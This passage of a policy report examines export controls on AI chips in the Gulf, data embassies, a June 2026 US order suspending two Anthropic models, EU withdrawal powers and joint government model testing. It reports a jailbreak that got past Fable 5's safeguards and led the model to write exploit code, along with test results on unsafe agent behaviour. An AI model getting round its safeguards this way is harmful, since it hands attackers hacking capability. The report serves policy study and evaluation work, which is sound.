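The November 2025 approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish, so outsiders can't tell what would count as a breach. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of making them public. According to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Bloomberg that his company already had safeguards against diversion of the chips and unauthorised remote access.

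More is known about an earlier contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement that Microsoft and G42 signed when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drafted it in consultation with both governments. It sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Microsoft told Reuters in 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and pursue them through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. This remedy is stronger than those in most arrangements between governments in this field. But the right to use it belongs to Microsoft, which has reasons to settle a dispute quietly because it owns part of G42 and sells services with it.

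Core42 then built a compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which grew out of the assurance agreement. G42 is also piloting a monitoring tool, the Common Operating Picture, which uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and is meant to show American partners in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg of Pax Silica has welcomed the tool and called it voluntary. This makes it a weaker control, since G42 could presumably switch it off without breaking any law. The tool also depends on G42 to connect every cluster. The Commerce Department has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities and could in principle compare the tool's reports with the machines on site.

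The July rule may have weakened the formal conditions. A licence can carry terms written for one buyer, but a chip that needs no licence is subject only to the general bans on diversion and forbidden uses. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the compliance system would stay (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis expects such systems to shape what American officials ask of other companies in the region (*BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). The expiry date is now G42's main incentive to keep its promises.

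### The campus in late 2026

The first advanced chips had arrived by May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The embassy says 500 megawatts will come online in 2026, but most accounts put the first phase at 200 megawatts. That phase was almost finished when El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* appeared in the autumn.

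War has changed the rest of the plan. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its zones there. That month, six people told Reuters that the UAE was rethinking how and where to build the campus, and it will probably disperse the data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Dispersal would make the campus harder to destroy, but inspectors would have more buildings to check and the links between the chips would be longer.

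G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approval if they have not "become US companies" by 6 April 2027, a phrase the rule does not define. It could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American firm or putting the most sensitive operations under a separate American board. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export control lawyers said they had never seen such a condition. G42 replied that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with whatever requirements applied to it. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the approval rather than restructure the company.

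The American companies on the campus also face uncertainty at home. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (The National, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened on 20 November to tax American firms that build data centres abroad. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have said they will investigate whether an Emirati purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the chip approvals.

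### Data embassies

If G42 became an American company, American law would apply to the data on its machines. G42 sells "sovereign AI", in which a foreign government rents computing power and is supposed to keep the legal control it would have at home. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would therefore ruin the product.

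A state can store data abroad under its own law by setting up a data embassy, a server site in another country. The best-known is Estonia's. In June 2017, Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg to keep copies of its government's essential databases there, because it feared that an invasion or a cyberattack could destroy the originals. The site has operated since 2019. Estonia owns the servers, which are in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg state. Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the room without Estonian approval, and its courts cannot have the equipment searched or seized. These protections are modelled on diplomatic law, but the treaty had to grant them specifically because a rented server room does not legally count as an embassy.

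The arrangement removes Luxembourg's coercive powers over the data, but Estonian law applies to the contents and European Union law still binds both countries. American warrants have little effect because no American cloud company controls the data. Luxembourg can still cut the electricity and the cables without entering the data centre. Estonia would then still have the originals at home, unless the disaster that the copies were meant to guard against had already happened.

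Saudi Arabia has proposed selling something similar on a larger scale. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would allow three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use under its own law. In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre, also under the foreign state's law. In a virtual hub, a cloud provider in Saudi Arabia would store its customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders.

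All three kinds of hub would limit how far Saudi law applies to the data. A private hub with its own staff and machines would come close to Estonia's position, although its chips would still need American export approval. A virtual hub is weaker because it protects the customer from the host but not from the provider's home government. If an American company ran a virtual hub for French hospitals, French law would govern the records and Saudi officials would have to respect that, but an American court could still order the company to hand over the records. Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French data, though he said it never had. Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting the data and keeping the keys. But the data has to be decrypted for an AI model to work on it, so they would also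 need something like a secure enclave while the model was running.

Host governments also have reasons to hesitate. Jesse Marks, a consultant on the region, told EnterpriseAM that a data embassy is "a big ask", because the host must accept sensitive work on its territory that it cannot see. The host risks little by storing copies of a land register. It would risk more by housing a hall of AI chips, which a guest state could use to train a model for breaking into other countries' networks. Luxembourg's terms would keep out inspectors who might discover this. A data embassy for AI would need some exception for agreed inspections, though each exception would weaken the immunity that a data embassy is meant to provide.

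### The dispute over SWIFT's payment records

The longest test of who has authority over data held abroad involves SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. For years it kept a full copy of its messages at each of two sites, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began to demand records from the Virginia site to trace terrorists' money. The messages included payments between Europeans that had nothing to do with the United States, but American subpoenas applied to them because a copy was held in Virginia.

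Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. Belgium's privacy commission found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law by complying with the Treasury's subpoenas, though it closed the case two years later. American law had required what European law forbade. SWIFT resolved the conflict by opening a new centre in Switzerland and, from the start of 2010, keeping messages from European countries in Europe. The subpoenas could no longer reach those messages through the Virginia site, so the United States had to negotiate.

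The European Parliament rejected a first, temporary agreement in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. It accepted a revised one in July, which took effect on 1 August 2010. Under this binding agreement, the US Treasury sends SWIFT a request for data and gives a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request identifies the data clearly, shows why the Treasury needs them and is as narrow as possible. The request must also exclude payments made through the euro area's common payment system. If Europol approves the request, SWIFT is legally bound to send the data, which it does in bulk because it does not pick out individual suspects' payments. Treasury analysts may search the data only if they already have a reason to link the subject of the search to terrorism, and overseers in Washington, including one appointed by the EU, can block a search. After five years, the Treasury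 must delete any data it has not extracted.

At first, Europol's check was weaker in practice than on paper. The Joint Supervisory Body, which then oversaw Europol's handling of personal data, inspected the work in November 2010 and found that the agency had approved all the Treasury's requests, although they were nearly identical and too vague for Europol to judge whether they met the conditions. American officials had given some of the justification orally to a few Europol staff, who could not take notes, so the inspectors had no record of it to examine. A later inspection found that the written requests had improved, but the bulk transfers continued.

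Europol was also a poor choice to approve requests, because European police receive leads from the programme and the agency had an interest in continuing the transfers. A court or data protection authority would have had less to gain from approving a request. The European Commission's joint reviews with the Americans were more favourable, and found that both sides were applying the safeguards and that the searches had helped terrorism investigations. These findings and the supervisory body's can both be true, because the supervisory body examined the decision to send the data, while the joint reviews mostly examined what happened afterwards.

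In 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that American intelligence was also collecting SWIFT data secretly, the European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension. The vote did not bind the Commission, which found no evidence of a breach and left the agreement in place. Either side can end it with six months' notice, but data already in Washington would stay there, under the agreement's rules, until the deletion date.

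SWIFT's move to Switzerland gave Europe more authority over the data than years of legal argument had. Similarly, a state that contributes records to a joint AI project would have the most power while the only copy is at home. If it did send data abroad, it would need a reviewer who sees the full reasons for each request, keeps a written record and does not benefit from approving it. However, the state could not count on deletion once a model had learned from the records.

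### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway have begun to discuss hosting but have not settled any of these questions. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), signed in Oslo on 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers committed to explore "secure and resilient commercial hosting of national compute assets and public workloads". Norway has plentiful clean power, and the ministers named clean energy and secure digital infrastructure among the two countries' strengths.

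The statement expresses intentions and creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. If British ministries used a Norwegian data centre under this statement alone, Norwegian police could presumably search it as they could any other business. A binding agreement like Estonia's could remove that power. The word "commercial" suggests that private companies would do the hosting, so the two governments would also have to consider where those companies are based. An American operator would still be subject to American warrants, whatever Britain and Norway had agreed.

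### The host's leverage and the supplier's

The UAE controls the land, the power grid and the police around the Abu Dhabi campus. It could cut the power, refuse visas to American engineers or take over the buildings. Unlike NATO's nuclear bombs, the chips have no American air force squadron guarding them. Nvidia says it builds no kill switches into its chips, so a host that seized them could probably keep using them for some time.

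The chips in a seized data centre would slowly wear out. In a 54-day training run in 2024 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about half of them caused by faults in the chips or their memory. Engineers can fix many such faults with a restart and replace the worst parts from stock. A host without new supplies would have to take parts from some machines to repair others, and it would lose the maker's software updates, which fix security holes and help newer models run well. These problems would not stop the data centre within weeks. Losing access to the next generation of chips would be more serious, because world computing capacity is growing so fast that a data centre with no new chips would soon matter much less.

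A threat to withhold a licence also works slowly. If G42's approval lapsed in April 2027, its existing chips would presumably keep running, but it would lose access to later ones. G42 could not easily buy elsewhere, because no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. The supplier therefore has more leverage over several years, but the host has more in a short crisis because the machines already in the building may be enough for its purposes.

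The models that operators keep on the site can matter more than the number of chips. If OpenAI served its best model from Abu Dhabi, the host could seize the copy of the weights stored there. The operators could delete the weights if they had warning, or keep their newest models at home and offer only older ones from abroad. Keeping the newest models at home would protect their weights but make the campus less useful to the Emirates, which want to do more than provide the site.

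Money ties the United States and the UAE together more tightly than the security conditions do. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Emirati funds own shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The UAE has also promised to match its domestic investment with investment in American data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Microsoft and Silver Lake would lose money if Washington cut off G42, and the United States wants to keep its military bases in the UAE. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute sees a "genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the big American cloud companies, and doubts that the new Congress will reverse the policy.

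He is probably right about a complete reversal, but smaller changes can still do harm. A tax on foreign data centres or a late renewal would leave the Emirates with half-empty buildings, even if Washington meant no punishment. Saudi Arabia is more exposed, because Humain has an ordinary licence that officials can revoke for one product or one user. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that this unpredictability is also an opportunity for the Gulf, as companies look for more stable places to keep their services. The attacks on Amazon's sites make that argument harder to sell to customers, who have to consider the risk of Iranian drones as well as rule changes in Washington.

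## The June 2026 US order that cut off two released models

The Emirates have American chips on their own soil, but a government that uses an American model through hosted access has little more than an account with the developer. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off that access. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. By the end of the night nobody could use either model, even in the United States.

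### Release, shutdown and return

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had set out a much gentler approach in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave security agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether its model was good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency would decide. The developer could then give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of new models.

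| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order on voluntary review |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm Washington time and shuts off both models for everyone |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts a list of organisations from the licence requirement, for Mythos 5 only |
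| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Anthropic's account of these events comes from its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Later accounts differ on some points. S&P Global (2026), for example, describes the government's reversal as partial, whereas Anthropic says that the controls on both models ended on 30 June. When the controls ended, however, only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to other partners, some of them foreign.

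The exemption of 26 June followed talks between Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, according to Fortune (2026). 9to5Mac reports that, as conditions of the final letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

### Why Americans lost access too

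Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not comply just by blocking internet addresses abroad, because the order also covered people such as a Canadian engineer working in Seattle and the company's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once, before Anthropic had a reliable way to check nationality.

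Lutnick may have wanted this result. According to a reporter's post copied in Backlist's *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the company would have to take the model down, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point". If the post is accurate, the department used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from Americans too, which export law does not obviously allow.

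Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. A future order could therefore cut off only foreigners. That would be worse for allies in one respect, because American customers, who also lost access in June, would have less reason to press for it to be restored.

### Two legal grounds and a new meaning of "export"

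The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials had used the same kind of letter for Nvidia's chips. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the June letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

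Both grounds already existed, but the department had never applied either to a model. The worldwide licensing system the Biden administration announced in January 2025 covered weights, not models themselves. Export law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item.

The treatment of hosted access was a bigger change, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the export control bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the source code and underlying technology stay where they are. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access. There would be little need for the bill if the bureau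 already had that power. The November rule on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad avoids this problem by requiring a licence to ship the chips.

Mayer Brown also found no precedent for the order's reach. The regulation on military intelligence targets particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. The firm accepted that the concern about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

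On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether the department had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one, unlike licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. His answer is reasonable for the intelligence regulation, but it does not address the act's separate procedure for emerging technologies.

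No court has ruled on the order or the legal theory behind it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It dropped the case after access returned, its law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore use the same theory again, and the next company to receive a letter will have to decide whether to obey it or challenge it.

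### The government's reasons and the objections

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a prompting technique, known as a jailbreak, that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

This understandably alarmed officials. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The company had given Mythos 5 only to trusted partners doing defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, differed mainly in its safeguards, so a jailbreak that removed all of them would have given any subscriber the capabilities of the restricted model.

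Anthropic denied that the Amazon technique did this. It said every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much smaller model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. If that is right, shutting down Fable 5 kept nothing from China that it didn't already have. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and its tests covered only what Amazon had demonstrated, so they could not rule out that a more determined attacker would have got further with the same method.

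When asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler told the committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, was responsible for such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have thought the original safeguards strong while Lutnick still thought them too weak for a model this capable, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation.

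Anthropic then trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Blocked requests go to an older model.

More than 120 security and technology professionals had meanwhile signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute, but that the June order did not meet that standard. It also warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release one, since none can make its safeguards perfect.

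The order is easiest to defend as an emergency measure. If officials believe the safeguards on a powerful hacking tool have failed, they have good reason to cut off access before they investigate. The lack of a time limit is harder to justify. Lutnick's restriction applied "until further notice", whereas the EU's emergency instructions for Galileo expire after four weeks unless the member states' governments act.

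### What allied governments could do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had spent part of the spring attacking Fable 5's safeguards to look for weaknesses. This gave Britain early knowledge of the model but no say in whether it stayed available. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic, so only Anthropic could apply for a licence. An allied government could lobby Washington or switch to another model. Anthropic's older models remained available, but Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the newest two set back allies' cyber capabilities.

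The order applied based on the user's nationality, so a domestic data centre would not have preserved a country's access. Anthropic would have had to stop serving a French ministry even from machines in France. France could have kept the model running only by seizing a copy of the weights, if there was one on its territory.

The exemption of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic said these were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The French government still could not use the model, although a French engineer at a listed American power company could use it again.

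Commentators drew blunter conclusions from this than governments did, perhaps because governments want access to the next model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a quiet shift of decisions about who may use frontier models from open politics into national security. The law firm's article on Mondaq questions whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American models that may disappear without warning.

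Britain seems to prefer agreeing rules with Washington to doing without American models. At the United Nations in September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a single set of global principles and standards for AI, with a leading role for AISI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

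The same week, news emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 but did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The request had no stated legal force, but after the June order neither company could be sure what would happen if it refused.

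### American review since June

OpenAI voluntarily limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models on the day of the partial exemption. It had shown the models to the government before launch, and at officials' request it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI said such limits should not become the long-term default because they keep the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The restricted period lasted two weeks (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). OpenAI lost some early sales but never had to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

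The framework Trump had ordered was ready in early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Officials described it to invited companies, and most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. It applies to closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, although a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that neither term was clearly defined (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Companies should submit a model when it is as close to ready for launch as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Several agencies take part.

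Allies do not know whether they can be among the "trusted partners" who get early access. When Axios asked about the framework, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework's text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

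That description is fair, even though the executive order says the opposite. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the voluntary process. Cooperating does not guarantee protection from such limits either, since Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks to test Fable 5 before its launch. De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models before release is reasonable, but wants the government to publish the level of ability that triggers a review while keeping its tests secret. Export officials have long done something similar for encryption by publishing a threshold for key length.

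The framework also leaves out a large part of the market. It does not restrict open models once their developers have released them, and Chinese companies have no reason to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an industry lobbyist saying the framework was never the right tool for models such as Kimi K3. Smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer government-approved closed models.

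The government has modest capacity to test models. CAISI, recently renamed to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted a few days in April and the next a few months, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress its findings, while others hope the connection will bring it more money and influence.

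Companies still make many of these decisions themselves. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model for failing internal safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The next day the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not settle who chooses the auditors. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

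### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a published law for decisions of this kind, the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

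Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model's availability in the Union, or withdraw or recall it. This is formally a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can present its case, and it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

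These rules are binding, but the power to enforce them is recent. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but under the Act the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. When Lutnick sent his letter seven weeks before that date, the Commission could not yet penalise a developer that refused to withdraw a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

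A European withdrawal would also apply to a smaller area. Anthropic could comply by blocking customers in the Union and still sell everywhere else. This would be easier than obeying the American order because it depends on customers' location, not their citizenship. The United States can stop a release worldwide because the company, its senior staff and its main offices are under American jurisdiction. The Commission can only threaten the company with loss of the European market and a fine large enough to matter to a company based elsewhere.

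The European procedure gives a developer much better protection against a mistaken or politically motivated decision, but it would probably be slower in an emergency. A model that was helping attackers could stay on sale while officials gathered evidence. Neither government could do much about an open model once people had downloaded its weights.

The US and the EU can each block Europeans from using an American frontier model, but neither can use that power to override the other's refusal. A hospital in Lyon can use such a model only while both allow it. The AI Act does not let the European Commission order a developer to keep serving Europeans, so the Commission's enforcement powers would not have helped against the June shutdown even if they had already taken effect.

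## Shared evaluation of models by several governments

Governments that have no say over the release of an American model can still test it if the developer lets them. A developer can give several governments' testers hosted access to the same model at once without handing over its weights. If two governments reach different conclusions, each can publish its own, and work can continue while they disagree. Control over release is harder to share because one government's refusal may deprive the others of the model, while a refusal to test deprives them only of some information.

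Testing a model restrains its developer only if someone can act on the results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier models but cannot impose decisions on companies or governments, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA. Still, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

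OpenAI was free to ignore that advice. When American officials worried about the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, they could do more than advise. The government was approving the model's first customers one by one, according to a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. If Britain had found the same danger, it could only have warned people.

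### The network of institutes

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network still had the same ten members in July 2026, although Germany, Brazil, Israel and China had set up their own institutes by then.

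In late 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, and Britain became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology presented the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing. The network develops and compares test methods, while any power over model release stays with the member governments.

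Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, ran one model through two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the published findings concerned the testing method rather than the model's results. In February 2025 Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

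The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest of the three and tested agents, which are models that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant.

Singapore led the half of the exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools, in nine languages including Telugu and Kiswahili. France and Kenya wrote some of the new tasks, and six institutes translated the material and checked the results in their own languages. The better model behaved safely in at most about 57% of cases in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. In an earlier exercise that tested only conversation, the best scores reached about 99%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but it suggests that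 a model that is safe in conversation may not be safe when it carries out tasks with tools.

The testers also tried two other models as judges. One disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and for most languages they were more lenient than the humans.

In the other half, led by Britain, three institutes ran two open models through hacking exercises and changed the settings to see how each one affected the results. One model did worse as the testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the simulated computers affected 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have understated their ability. Two competent institutes could therefore test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is.

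The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing what to measure, getting the best performance out of a model, keeping logs and making results comparable. The French institute separately advised evaluators with few resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. For most of the network's members, a test can inform only smaller decisions, such as whether their own ministries should use a model.

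### What institutes keep to themselves

In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute proposes that evaluators should explain their purpose, methods, uncertainties and the exact version they tested. They should withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test, such as questions about weapons or cyberattacks and the details of successful jailbreaks. A published question can also end up in a later model's training data, and a good score may then show only that the model was trained on the answer.

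*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that Britain and the United States are in a special position because frontier AI companies operate in both countries. It advises their AI safety institutes to share some kinds of information with the international network of institutes, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Each institute still decides what to share, since this advice is not binding. If the two institutes followed it, members without frontier developers would depend on Britain and the United States for much of what they knew.

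### The OpenMined trial

Testing a model can expose the developer's secrets or the evaluator's. An evaluator that runs a test on its own machines needs the model's weights, which it could leak. If the developer runs the test, it sees the questions and could train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect the evaluator's secrets less well than the developer's.

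In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, worked with AISI and Anthropic on a trial evaluation meant to keep both the model and the test questions private. They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of its own, and AISI supplied five rows of a public set of biology questions in place of its secret ones. The enclave ran OpenMined's PySyft software on an Nvidia H100 chip and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial.

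Each organisation first put its material on its own server, along with a fake version with the same structure. A researcher could write the test using only the fakes, then submit the code with rules for how it would use the real material and who would get the results. Both organisations reviewed the code and the rules, and either could refuse. They could also check a cryptographic certificate showing that the enclave was running the software they had agreed on. After both had signed, the model and the questions went to the enclave encrypted. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher, and then shut down, erasing what was left.

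Anthropic could read the test code but not the questions. AISI could not read the model's weights, although the trial did not hide its architecture, or how its parts fit together. Both had a log of everything that happened.

Trask and colleagues report that writing and approving the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took up only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave, so that figure must cover something different. Neither figure seems to include setting up the servers. In the timings from Trask and colleagues, most of the time went on agreeing on the test, and negotiations over a real model and real weapons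 questions would surely take longer.

The largest models run on many chips, which raises problems that the trial, with one chip and five questions, could not expose. The partners would have to schedule work across a cluster of enclaves, track its progress and agree who pays. The timing of messages between the chips might reveal how the model works. Developers would also want to hide the architecture. The participants asked for a simpler sign that the system was secure, like the lock icon in a web browser. Beers and Toner think the basic research is done and mainly engineering remains, but Trask and colleagues, who ran the trial, say the timing problem still needs research.

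The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026. AVERI, an independent evaluator, and then Singapore's institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. Flash-Lite is a small model, so the test did not show whether the method works for the largest ones. The test also ran in enclaves in Google's own cloud. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly useful for government tests of models' hacking ability.

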